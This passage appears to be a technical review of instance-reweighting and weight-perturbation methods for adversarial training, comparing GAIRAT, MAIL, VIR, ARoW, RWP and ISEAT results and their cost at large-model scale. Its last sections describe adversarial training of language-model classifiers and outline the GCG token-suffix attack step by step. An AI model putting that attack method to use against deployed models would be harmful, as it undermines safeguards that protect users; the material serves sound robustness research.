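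Later measurements contradict the comparison. Three groups tested ResNet-18s with this kind of attack and found 50% to 52% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training, but only 40% to 46% for GAIRAT. Both methods train only on PGD examples, so if that were the problem, both should lose similar amounts of accuracy under other attacks. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 4 points for ordinary training and 21 points for GAIRAT.

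Training on a different attack does not fix the weakness either. Gao and colleagues trained on C&W examples with GAIRAT's weight formula, and robustness to C&W fell in the same way as before. When Wang and colleagues used C&W examples with their own weighting method, accuracy under PGD rose from 55.3% to 65.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 44.2% to 37.2%.

One result in the GAIRAT paper holds up under AutoAttack. A WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra machine-labelled images reached 59.64% accuracy, compared with 59.53% for the same training method without geometry-aware weights. This gain of 0.1 points is far too small to count as an improvement. The weighted version, GAIR-RST, also changes more than the weights. It trains on a PGD example and a C&W example of each image, with penalties weighted by $\omega$ and $1 - \omega$. The two weights add up to 1, so a guarded image's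 weight shifts from one attack to the other and the image stays in training.

### Better weights for the cross-entropy loss

If the choice of attack is not the cause, the weights are the most likely one. Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. They also found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differed considerably from the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W, so an image that gets little weight in GAIRAT may be highly vulnerable to another attack.

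Researchers have tried to repair the weights in several ways. Margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces $\kappa$ with a probabilistic margin, the correct class's probability minus that of its strongest rival:

$$M = p_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x')$$

It runs from −1, for a confident error, to 1. Unlike $\kappa$ it is continuous, and it depends on where the attack ended but not on the route. In MAIL-AT, which weights the cross-entropy on attacked images, the raw weight is

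$$\frac{1}{1+e^{10(M+0.5)}}$$

and the weights in each batch are then rescaled to average 1. This is a steep function. An attacked image that the network gets wrong by a margin of 0.5 has a raw weight of 0.5, while one exactly on the boundary has 0.007. MAIL-AT measures vulnerability more finely than GAIRAT but still nearly ignores many images.

Locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), from Gao and colleagues, gives every image a total weight of at least $C$. Each attacked version of the image gets a weight $a(1-V)^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $V$ measures how well the network withstands that attack. For PGD, $V$ is the correct class's probability on the attacked image; for C&W, it is the correct class's margin over the highest-scoring other class. If the attacked versions' combined weight is below $C$, the clean image gets the difference. For example, if $C = 1$ and the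 only attacked version has weight 0.3, the clean image gets 0.7.

Fakorede and colleagues combine two measures in vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR). One is the network's confidence on the clean image, and the other is how much the attack changes its output. In VIR-AT the weight is

$$7\,e^{-10\,p_y(x)} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + 0.007$$

When the KL divergence is 0.5, an image gets a weight of 0.18 if the clean probability of its correct class is 0.3, and 0.0074 if that probability is 0.9. The constant at the end is a floor that keeps the weights of easy images above zero.

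The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, with the spread across repeated runs.

| Method | Network | Ordinary adversarial training | With weights | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT | ResNet-18 | 44.90 ± 0.53 | 44.22 ± 0.21 | −0.3 |
| MAIL-AT | WRN-32-10 | 48.46 ± 0.46 | 47.10 ± 0.22 | −3.0 |
| LRAT | ResNet-18 | 48.57 ± 0.11 | 48.60 ± 0.20 | −0.1 |
| LRAT | WRN-32-10 | 46.21 ± 0.14 | 46.13 ± 0.15 | −0.4 |
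| VIR-AT | ResNet-18 | 47.92 ± 0.35 | 48.21 ± 0.08 | +0.5 |
| VIR-AT | WRN-34-10 | 51.90 ± 0.28 | 51.94 ± 0.22 | +1.0 |

None of the three beats ordinary adversarial training here by more than run-to-run noise, and MAIL-AT is worse on the wide network. All three look better under PGD, however. On the ResNet-18, VIR-AT gained 4.8 points under 100-step PGD and MAIL-AT gained 6.3. These methods mostly remove GAIRAT's weakness but don't deliver the robustness GAIRAT seemed to offer.

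VIR-AT did slightly better than ordinary training in one setting. On a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images, it reached 62.95% under AutoAttack, compared with 62.42%, with a spread of about 0.1 points. The weighting might not explain the whole gain. The published algorithm does not rescale the weights, so when weighting begins, an easy image's weight drops from 1 to less than 0.01. This acts like a sharp cut in the learning rate, which can limit robust overfitting on its own.

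Varying VIR-AT's weight floor on a ResNet-18 gives the best evidence that near-zero weights cause the problem. Without a floor, the network scored 57.2% under PGD and 47.3% under AutoAttack. With a floor of 0.007, it scored 56.4% under PGD and 48.2% under AutoAttack. Raising the floor to 0.1 left AutoAttack accuracy at 48.2% but lowered PGD accuracy to 53.5%, most of the way back to the 51.6% of ordinary training. The increase from 0.007 to 0.1 therefore removed about three points of the apparent gain under PGD without reducing robustness under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

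### Weights on the TRADES penalty

Weighting has worked better in TRADES, provided that the weight is applied to the KL penalty. GAIR-TRADES applies it to the clean cross-entropy, and in ResNet-18 tests by Wang and colleagues it scored 44.4% under AutoAttack, 3.7 points below TRADES. When the weight is on the penalty, every clean image still counts fully in the classification loss, and only the penalty for outputs that change under attack varies between images.

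MAIL-TRADES weights the penalty by $1/(1+e^{2M})$, which varies much less than the formula in MAIL-AT. The largest possible raw weight is about seven times the smallest. Wang and colleagues also tried a step function with two weights, 0.8 for vulnerable images and 0.2 for the rest. It reached 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for the smooth function, so using a continuous range of weights seems to matter little.

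VIR-TRADES uses the VIR formula with other constants, including a floor of 1.6.

ARoW, short for anti-robust weighted regularisation, starts from an upper bound on robust error. Yang and colleagues observe that an attack on a correctly classified image can succeed only if it changes the prediction and leaves the correct class with a probability of at most one half. They replace the condition on the probability with $2(1-p_y(x'))$, which is at least 1 whenever that condition holds, and the change of prediction with the KL divergence. The resulting loss is

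$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + 2\lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x')\big)$$

where the cross-entropy uses slightly softened labels. An attacked image whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty factor of $1.8\lambda$, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets $0.2\lambda$. MART has a similar factor but computes it from the clean image. The KL divergence is not itself an upper bound on changes of prediction, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the bound motivates the loss without guaranteeing anything about it.

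All accuracies in the next table were also measured under AutoAttack. The ± figures for ARoW are standard errors over three runs, and the others are standard deviations over four or five.

| Method | Network | TRADES | With weights | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.10 ± 0.26 | 50.60 ± 0.22 | −2.2 |
| MAIL-TRADES | WRN-32-10 | 53.40 ± 0.37 | 53.90 ± 0.22 | −2.4 |
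| VIR-TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.32 ± 0.19 | 51.03 ± 0.16 | −1.5 |
| VIR-TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 53.09 ± 0.18 | 54.55 ± 0.26 | −0.3 |
| ARoW | ResNet-18 | 49.63 ± 0.25 | 51.33 ± 0.18 | +0.1 |
| ARoW | WRN-34-10 | 54.31 ± 0.08 | 55.15 ± 0.14 | +1.8 |

Most of these gains are larger than the variation between runs, except for the MAIL-TRADES gain on the wide network, which is about as large as that variation. But MAIL-TRADES lost more than two points of clean accuracy on both networks, and TRADES can already exchange clean accuracy for robustness through its penalty factor. On CIFAR-100, MAIL-TRADES kept nearly the same clean accuracy as TRADES and was no more robust.

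The comparison for VIR-TRADES is also flawed because its penalty is larger than the baselines' once weighting begins. Its penalty factor is 5 and its weights have a floor of 1.6, so every image then has a penalty of at least 8. The TRADES baselines used 4 on the ResNet-18 and 6 on the wide network. A fair test would compare VIR-TRADES with an unweighted penalty of the same average strength.

The evidence for ARoW is the strongest because Yang and colleagues varied its penalty factor. On ResNet-18, ARoW had 2.9 points more clean accuracy than TRADES at one setting, with equal robustness, and was 1.7 points more robust at another, with equal clean accuracy. These gains therefore can't be explained by trading clean accuracy for robustness, or the reverse. On the wide network, softened labels explain only part of ARoW's gain. TRADES with softened labels reached 54.66% robust accuracy, half a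 point below ARoW, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

ARoW's robustness gain over TRADES on the wide network depends on weight averaging. Without it, ARoW scored 52.95% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 53.16%, although ARoW's clean accuracy was still two points higher. ARoW also outperformed TRADES when both were combined with AWP on a ResNet-18. It reached 50.6%, compared with 49.6% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher.

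Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by the probability that an ordinary adversarially trained network gave the correct class under attack, to see which images benefited. In the group with probabilities below 0.3, ARoW withstood PGD-10 on 357 images and TRADES did so on 317. In the group above 0.7, the two were almost equal, at 3,529 and 3,524. One would expect this pattern if ARoW's advantage came from the extra weight on vulnerable images.

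Yet a nearly opposite rule did almost as well. Yang and colleagues derived a second bound whose penalty grows with the network's confidence in the correct class on the clean image, so images that are hard to classify even without an attack count least. On the WRN-34-10, the resulting method scored 54.8% under APGD-DLR, compared with 55.2% for ARoW and 51.9% for MART, and its clean accuracy was 88.5%. Both rules give a large weight to images that the network classifies confidently until they are attacked, but only ARoW gives a large weight to images that the network is unsure about from the start. GAIRAT gives its largest weights to both kinds of image.

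## Experiments on which training examples matter

GAIRAT gives nearly all the weight in a batch to images on which PGD fools the network in a few steps. Its poor results under AutoAttack could mean that these are the wrong images to emphasise, or only that the others get too little weight. To find out which images matter, researchers have changed the treatment of one group at a time and retrained the network.

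### Opposite treatments of boundary examples

A boundary example is a correctly classified training image that lies close to the network's decision boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL give boundary examples extra weight because these images are the least robust and should have the most influence on where the boundary ends up.

Other methods train less aggressively on the same images. MMA (max-margin adversarial training, 2020) replaces the single perturbation limit with one for each image that adapts to the image's distance from the boundary, and it does not attack images that the network already misclassifies. HAT (helper-based adversarial training, 2022) adds artificial "helper" examples meant to stop training from pushing the boundary further from the images than necessary.

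The case for treating boundary examples gently is mostly about clean accuracy. To classify a boundary example correctly under a full-strength attack, the network must bend its boundary around the whole epsilon-ball. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, describe the resulting complicated boundary as a widely accepted reason why adversarial training reduces accuracy on new clean images. Dong and colleagues argue for gentler treatment because a fully certain label may be wrong for attacked versions of these examples. Their remedy, temporal ensembling (TE), penalises the network when its prediction for an attacked image differs from a running average of its earlier predictions.

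These positions are compatible in principle, because the strength of the attack on an image and the weight of its loss are separate settings. GAIR-FAT, for instance, attacks easily fooled images more gently but gives their losses more weight.

Published results do not clearly favour either side. Yanyun Wang and colleagues collected these accuracies for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and ran the plain baseline themselves:

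| Method | Treatment of boundary examples | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Same as other images | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 58.4% | 17.5% |
| MAIL | More weight | 60.7% | 22.4% |
| MMA | Adapted perturbation limit | 60.6% | 18.4% |
| HAT | Helper examples | 59.2% | 23.8% |
| TE | Predictions held near earlier ones | 56.5% | 26.3% |

The figures come from several papers with different training settings, so a difference of one or two points means little. But MMA lost almost as much robustness as GAIRAT, so gentler treatment can also fail badly.

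### Weakening the attack on one group at a time

Yanyun Wang and colleagues also tested boundary examples directly. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD but, like MMA, did not attack misclassified images. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary example if an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make the network misclassify it. In separate runs, they reduced the attack limit to 0.8/255 or zero for either the boundary examples or the other correctly classified images.

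Reducing the attack on boundary examples barely changed the network's robustness, and clean accuracy improved when the attack strength was suitable. Reducing the attack on the other images seriously harmed robustness.

However, the two groups probably differ greatly in size. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, measured how far they had to move each CIFAR-10 training image, in the direction found by PGD, before an adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18 changed its prediction. About 20% of the images changed class within the usual limit, and only about 5% within a third of it. Fewer than 5%, or under 2,500 of the 50,000 images, should therefore change class within a tenth of the limit, at least once the network is fairly robust. Adversarial training stays almost intact when the attack is removed from such a small group, but comes close to ordinary training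 when it is removed from all the other images.

The MART experiment avoided this problem by comparing two subsets of equal size, and attacking the misclassified images mattered far more than attacking the other subset. Yanyun Wang and colleagues left misclassified images unattacked in every run, so they did not measure the effect of attacking the group that mattered most in the MART experiment. A fairer test of boundary examples would compare weakening the attack on them with weakening it on an equally large random sample of the other images.

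### Whether the result refutes GAIRAT

Yanyun Wang and colleagues conclude that changing either the weights or the perturbations of certain boundary examples does little to improve robustness. Their experiment supports this only for perturbations, because they changed the perturbation $\delta_i$ of each image, whereas GAIRAT changes the weight $\omega_i$ of its loss. An image with no perturbation still has its full weight in the loss, and the network still learns to classify its clean version. Raising $\omega_i$ gives the same attacked image more influence on training and, because GAIRAT normalises the weights within a batch, gives every other image in the batch less.

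GAIRAT also emphasises a much larger group of images. One PGD step of 2/255 is longer than 0.8/255, so most of the boundary examples in this experiment would cross the boundary on the first step and have $\kappa = 1$. GAIRAT's standard formula gives large weights to all images with $\kappa$ up to about 4, including misclassified images, which have $\kappa = 0$.

The harm from weakening the attack on the other images is harder to reconcile with GAIRAT. Late in training, GAIRAT gives most of those images a weight close to zero, so the network hardly trains on their attacked versions. It recomputes $\kappa$ whenever an image comes up, so an image regains its weight once PGD can fool it easily. But $\kappa$ only measures vulnerability to PGD, and other attacks can fool images that PGD cannot. In the VIR-AT experiment, adding a small minimum weight for easy images improved robustness under AutoAttack,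 which also suggests that near-zero weights do harm.

Yanyun Wang and colleagues based their method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), on this finding. RAAT attacks boundary examples at a tenth of the usual limit. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and attacks both. It trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

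On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9% and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7%. An earlier method that also trains for consistent predictions across altered copies of an image, but doesn't treat boundary examples differently, reached 47.7% and 83.4%. The RAAT paper reports that both parts of the method help, but the gentler attack can account for only a small part of the 1.2-point gain in AutoAttack accuracy.

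### Weight perturbation for low-loss examples only

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* examines a similar question for AWP, which chooses its weight perturbation using every attacked image in the batch. Yu and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and chose the perturbation using only images whose loss fell within a certain range. They tried five separate ranges, from 0–1 up to 4–5, and six wider ones starting at zero.

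Using only low-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, while using only high-loss images did not and made the network less robust. The researchers conclude that overfitting comes from memorising attacked images that are easy to learn, and that protecting the network against weight changes that affect hard images wastes capacity.

Their method, robust weight perturbation (RWP), replaces AWP's single step on the weights with this procedure:

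1. Attack the images with PGD-10 and start with no weight perturbation, $v = 0$.
2. Compute the loss of each attacked image at the weights $w + v$, and select the images whose loss is at most a threshold $c_{\min}$.
3. If there are none, stop. Otherwise, add the gradient of their total loss to $v$ and rescale $v$ to the length $\gamma\|w\|$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times.
5. Compute the training gradient at $w + v$ on the whole batch, apply it to $w$, and remove $v$.

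Suppose four attacked images have losses of 0.3, 1.2, 1.9 and 3.5, and the threshold is 1.7. Only the first two determine the initial perturbation. If that perturbation raises the second image's loss to 1.8, the next perturbation step uses only the first image. The training update still uses all four, so RWP does not discard hard images the way GAIRAT discards easy ones.

Early in training, most losses are above the threshold, so RWP starts out much like ordinary adversarial training. A threshold of zero would make it ordinary adversarial training throughout, and an infinite threshold would make it AWP with more steps.

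The selection considerably changes the direction of the perturbation. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1 - p_y$, which is 0.26 for a loss of 0.3 and 0.97 for a loss of 3.5. High-loss images therefore tend to dominate the direction of AWP's perturbation, although the low-loss images seem to be the ones that matter for overfitting.

The "low loss" group includes many attacked images that the network gets wrong. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is a loss of 1.7, which means that the network gives the correct class a probability of only 18%. For CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%. RWP therefore mainly excludes images on which the network does little better than guessing, or is confidently wrong.

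### How much RWP gains under different attacks

Yu and colleagues measured these robust accuracies on the PreAct ResNet-18 under PGD-20, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the last.

| Dataset | Plain adversarial training | AWP | RWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.3 / 45.1% | 55.5 / 54.6% | 58.6 / 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.8 / 21.0% | 30.9 / 30.5% | 31.2 / 30.6% |
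| SVHN | 53.2 / 45.1% | 59.5 / 55.2% | 61.2 / 57.5% |

RWP nearly eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but AWP had already removed most of it. On CIFAR-100, RWP's lead over AWP is about the size of the variation between runs. On SVHN, robust accuracy with RWP still fell by 3.7 points between the best and last checkpoints, so low-loss images do not explain all of the robust overfitting there.

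Tests on wide networks show how much the gain depends on the attack:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.5% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 52.2% |
| With AWP | 85.7% | 58.6% | 55.8% | 53.6% |
| With RWP | 86.9% | 62.9% | 56.6% | 54.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.6% | 59.2% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| TRADES with RWP | 86.1% | 60.5% | 58.1% | 57.2% |

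With plain adversarial training, RWP scored 4.3 points higher than AWP under PGD-20, but only 0.8 higher under C&W and 1.0 higher under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent gain therefore depends on the attack using cross-entropy. GAIRAT showed the same pattern much more strongly. RWP may also leave the logits closer together, because it perturbs the weights against an attacked image only once the network starts to classify that image well. Yu and colleagues did not rescale the logits to test this.

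They say that RWP's advantage across attacks rules out gradient masking. RWP's lead under AutoAttack does show that the improvement is real, but the PGD figure greatly overstates its size.

The results with TRADES are more convincing. RWP's lead over AWP was larger under AutoAttack (1.9 points) than under PGD-20 (1.3 points), and clean accuracy also rose by 1.6 points. With RST, RWP's AutoAttack accuracy was 60.4%, and AWP's was 59.8%.

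RWP also takes up to ten steps on the weights, while AWP takes one, so the selection of images might not explain RWP's whole lead. Yu and colleagues found that more steps helped, up to about seven. But the selection probably matters too, because Wu and colleagues had found little benefit from extra steps when every image determined the perturbation, and Yu and colleagues found that changing only the threshold also affected robustness.

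### Adding weight perturbation to GAIRAT

Jiang and Chiang proposed geometry-aware weight perturbation (GAWP) to improve GAIRAT. They plotted the weight loss landscape of a network trained with GAIRAT and found that the network had settled in a sharp minimum, so they added weight perturbation to flatten it. Their baselines include RWP, and their code uses the same ten-step setting for the weight perturbation.

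They trained with PGD, tested with AutoAttack, and treated a smaller gap between accuracy under the two attacks as a sign that robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks. This is a sensible test for a method based on GAIRAT. They acknowledge having no theoretical reason to expect GAWP to improve robustness. A sharp minimum is also an incomplete explanation of GAIRAT's weakness, because it does not obviously account for GAIRAT doing so much worse against attacks based on differences between logits.

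### Protecting the most vulnerable images

Li and Spratling argue for nearly the opposite of RWP. They define an image's adversarial vulnerability as the amount by which the attack raises its loss:

$$\mathrm{AV} = L(x+\delta) - L(x)$$

A vulnerability of 1 means that the attack divides the correct class's probability by about 2.7.

They found that vulnerability became more uneven during adversarial training. The most vulnerable tenth of the training images grew more vulnerable even as the average adversarial loss fell. They call this a "robust shortcut". For example, if two images each have an adversarial loss of 1.0, training can lower the average by reducing one loss to 0.2 while the other rises to 1.5.

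Li and Spratling found that about half the training images kept their predicted class at twice the usual perturbation limit. About 14% kept it however far the images were moved in the attack's direction, even when people could no longer recognise them. Li and Spratling object to RWP because they think training should not spend more effort on images it has already made excessively robust.

To test their account, they fine-tuned an adversarially trained network for ten epochs, penalizing the difference between its logits for clean and attacked images in only the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. As they strengthened the penalty, vulnerability became more even across images and test robustness under PGD-50 rose, but clean accuracy fell. In a related comparison, 12.4% of training images had a vulnerability of at least 1 after plain adversarial training, compared with 5.5% after AWP and 0.1%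 with the penalty.

Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), combines the penalty with AWP:

$$L(x_i+\delta_i;\, w+v) + \lambda\, a_i\, \big\|z(x_i+\delta_i;\, w+v) - z(x_i;\, w)\big\|^2$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits. The $m$ images in a batch are ranked by vulnerability, and the factor $a_i$ falls with rank from 1 for the most vulnerable image to $1/m$ for the least. In a batch of four, the factors are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so some of the penalty applies even to the least vulnerable image, and its adversarial loss is not reduced.

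On a WRN-34-10, ISEAT reached 56.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.4% for plain adversarial training, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Li and Spratling then fine-tuned one network with different parts of the method to find out where the gain came from:

| Added to adversarial training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| Penalty alone, weighted by rank | 84.10% | 54.50% |
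| AWP alone | 86.04% | 55.26% |
| AWP and penalty, all images equal | 85.15% | 56.20% |
| AWP and penalty, most vulnerable tenth only | 85.53% | 56.36% |
| AWP and penalty, weighted by rank | 85.63% | 56.46% |

Weighting by vulnerability added only 0.26 points, which is close to the variation between runs. The rest of the three-point gain came from combining AWP with the penalty, regardless of which images the penalty emphasised.

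Uneven vulnerability does not explain overfitting well either. With the weakest penalty tested, the drop from the best checkpoint to the last shrank from 5.2 points to 1.0, but the standard deviation of vulnerability fell only from 0.32 to 0.29. That run also used AWP, which probably prevented most of the overfitting.

Li and Spratling also cite ISEAT's nine-point lead over FAT as evidence that methods should not use weaker attacks on vulnerable images. But FAT has neither weight perturbation nor the logit penalty, so the lead cannot be attributed to the choice of images alone. With extra machine-labelled images, ISEAT reached 61.6%, compared with 60.4% for RST with RWP. For training without extra images, Li and Spratling compare ISEAT only with plain RWP, which reached 54.6%. TRADES with RWP is a closer match because the TRADES penalty resembles ISEAT's. Yu and colleagues measured 57.2%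 for that combination on the same architecture.

### Readings that fit the experiments

The evidence supports GAIRAT's explanation of robust overfitting more than its remedy. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues blamed the overfitting on the growing number of safe images, and RWP stops most of it by making low-loss images harder to fit. But robustness collapsed when Yanyun Wang and colleagues weakened the attack on images away from the boundary, so the network also needs to train on attacked versions of these images. Both findings make sense if safe images account for much of a network's robustness and much of its overfitting. A method should then keep attacking them at full strength while making them harder to memorise, which RWP does and GAIRAT does not.

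A vulnerable image can still matter more than a less vulnerable one. That would explain the result of the MART experiment with equal-sized groups, and ARoW's gains from putting more of the TRADES penalty on vulnerable images. But it does not justify giving the other images near-zero weights.

The choice of images may also matter less than its advocates suggest. RWP and ISEAT emphasise nearly opposite groups, yet both improve on AWP under AutoAttack. In ISEAT, the choice made almost no difference. The best evidence that it matters comes from RWP, which gains about half a point to two points over AWP. But RWP chooses which images determine the weight perturbation, not which ones count most in the loss.

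RWP's results are also compatible with Dong and colleagues' explanation that the network overfits by memorising unsuitable labels for images near the boundary. These images probably have high loss at first, but their loss falls once the network has memorised their labels. Because RWP selects images by their current loss, it would then start to perturb the weights against them too. Grouping images by their loss before overfitting begins, and keeping those groups fixed for the rest of training, would show whether the harmful images were easy from the start or became easy through memorisation.

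## What the methods cost to run on large models

Most experiments so far used networks with fewer than 50 million weights, where an extra gradient takes very little compute. Large language models have billions of weights, and training them takes many devices. At that scale, AWP's overhead depends on the kind of input attack, memory and how the devices divide the work.

### Counting passes

Nearly all training time goes into forward passes, which compute a network's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per update. PGD-10 adversarial training needs 11, including ten for the attack and one for the update. AWP needs one more to find the weight perturbation, for a total of 12.

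AWP raises the number of passes from 11 to 12, an increase of 9%. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports about 8% more training time. This is slightly lower because work such as loading images takes equally long with or without AWP. The increase could be somewhat higher in well-optimised code, because an attack on the inputs does not need gradients for the weights, which account for about half the work of a backward pass. Skipping them cuts the computation in each PGD step by a third, and AWP's extra pass then adds 13%.

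When the input attack takes $K$ steps, the extra pass for the weight perturbation increases training computation by a fraction $1/(K+1)$, so the relative increase is larger for attacks with fewer steps. SAM uses no input attack ($K=0$), so the extra pass doubles the computation.

| Training | Passes without weight perturbation | Passes with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SAM) | 1 | 2 | 100% |
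| Single-step adversarial training | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| PGD-10 adversarial training | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| TRADES with a ten-step attack | 12 | 14 | 17% |

TRADES costs more because its loss uses both clean and attacked images, and AWP has to process both sets again at the perturbed weights.

More thorough versions of AWP quickly lose this advantage. Three rounds of attacks on images and weights take 34 passes per update, about three times as many as plain adversarial training. Wu and colleagues found that the extra rounds improved robustness only a little. RWP can take up to ten steps on the weights, for 21 passes in total, so it may need 75% more computation than AWP to achieve its lead.

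GAIRAT adds almost no compute to PGD, but it can't easily use a faster attack. With a single step, $\kappa$ is 0 if the network misclassifies the clean image and 1 otherwise, so it doesn't measure distance from the boundary. GAIRAT's standard formula would then give correctly classified images a weight of about 0.00005, and after the burn-in period the network would train almost entirely on images it misclassifies even without an attack.

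### Memory

AWP and SAM must store either the weight perturbation or a copy of the original weights to undo the perturbation after each update. Either one takes as much memory as the model's weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights at four bytes each, that is 44 megabytes. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, it is 140 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte accelerator can hold.

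How much this matters depends on what else is in memory. Full training with the Adam optimiser typically needs about 16 bytes per weight for weights, gradients and running averages, or 1,120 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight model, so another 140 gigabytes adds an eighth. Many such runs also keep a more precise four-byte copy of every weight, and a program could restore the perturbed weights from that copy instead of storing another one.

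The extra copy is a larger burden in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models with little memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A perturbation of the full matrix would have 256 times as many entries as the correction has trainable numbers.

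At low numerical precision, rounding would also erase or distort much of AWP's perturbation. AWP usually changes a layer's weights by 0.5% or 1% of their norm, and neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. The small networks in the original experiments would not have had this problem at four-byte precision.

### Splitting the work across devices

In data-parallel training, every device holds the whole model and processes part of the batch. The devices then exchange and average their weight gradients so that they all make the same update. PGD doesn't need this exchange, because each image is on one device. PGD-10 adversarial training therefore takes 11 passes per update but exchanges weight gradients only once.

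If all devices share one AWP perturbation, they have to average their gradients an extra time to find it. This doubles the gradient traffic, although computation rises by only 9%. For the 70-billion-weight model, the gradients occupy 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a slow network could push AWP's overhead well above 9%.

Each device can instead perturb the weights using only its own images, which needs no extra communication between devices. *Momentum-SAM* (Becker, Altrock and Risse, 2024) mentions per-device perturbations as an existing form of SAM. Fewer images then share each perturbation, but smaller groups helped SAM in ordinary training, so there is some reason to expect that this would not hurt AWP.

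Models too large for one device need sharding, in which each device permanently stores only a slice of the weights and collects the rest of a layer when it needs it. Sharding the 140-gigabyte copy over 64 devices puts only 2.2 gigabytes on each, but the devices must communicate more. In a typical setup, they collect the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and then combine the gradients. If each of these counts as one transfer of the model, a PGD step takes two transfers and a training pass takes three. PGD-10 adversarial training therefore needs 23 transfers per update, and AWP raises this to 26, or 13% more.

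Per-device perturbations work poorly with sharding. Each device would need its own perturbation for the entire model, so it would have to store the full 140 gigabytes that sharding was meant to split across devices.

### Adversarial training on language models

Adversarial training can take very little compute compared with pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a huge amount of text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then trained them against attacks that add a few tokens (words or parts of words) to the text. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added the attacked versions to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

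A forward pass takes an estimated two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes four. Pythia's pretraining on 300 billion tokens therefore took about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ operations per weight. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of that compute reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%.

That 0.001% equals the compute used for ordinary training on three million tokens. For the largest Pythia classifier, with 11.6 billion weights, it comes to about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or roughly 35 minutes on a chip that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second. Howe and colleagues estimate that most of the newer Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 10.5 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Pythia, so for a model of equal size the same adversarial training would take 1/35 of the share of pretraining compute.

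However, these percentages come from narrow tasks with only two possible answers, and the training attack adds only ten tokens to the end of the text. No model reliably withstood the attack when the tokens were added at the beginning. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation in total. At every model size, doubling the compute for adversarial training increased the compute the attacker needed, but by less than a factor of two. A chatbot that has to refuse harmful requests in any wording would probably need far more training than a spam filter.

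### Why attacks on text are slower

PGD can change every pixel slightly, and a small step in the direction of the gradient usually raises the loss. Text doesn't allow small steps, because a token can only be replaced by another token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token endings, and the gradient only roughly indicates which replacements would help the attack.

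Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the main attack in these experiments, therefore combines gradients with trial and error:

1. Compute the gradient for the added tokens.
2. Use it to list the 256 most promising replacements at each position.
3. Try 128 candidate texts, each with one token replaced.
4. Keep the best candidate and repeat.

For a 500-token text, the gradient takes about 3,000 operations per weight, and running the 128 candidates in full takes another 128,000. One GCG step therefore takes about 44 times as much computation as one PGD step. Programs can avoid most of this computation by storing the results for the unchanged beginning of the text and recomputing only the last ten tokens. The candidates then take about 2,600 operations per weight, and a GCG step takes about twice as much computation as a PGD step. But GCG also needs more steps. Howe and colleagues increased the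 number of steps from 8 to 64 during training, because weak attacks rarely succeeded once the models had become robust.

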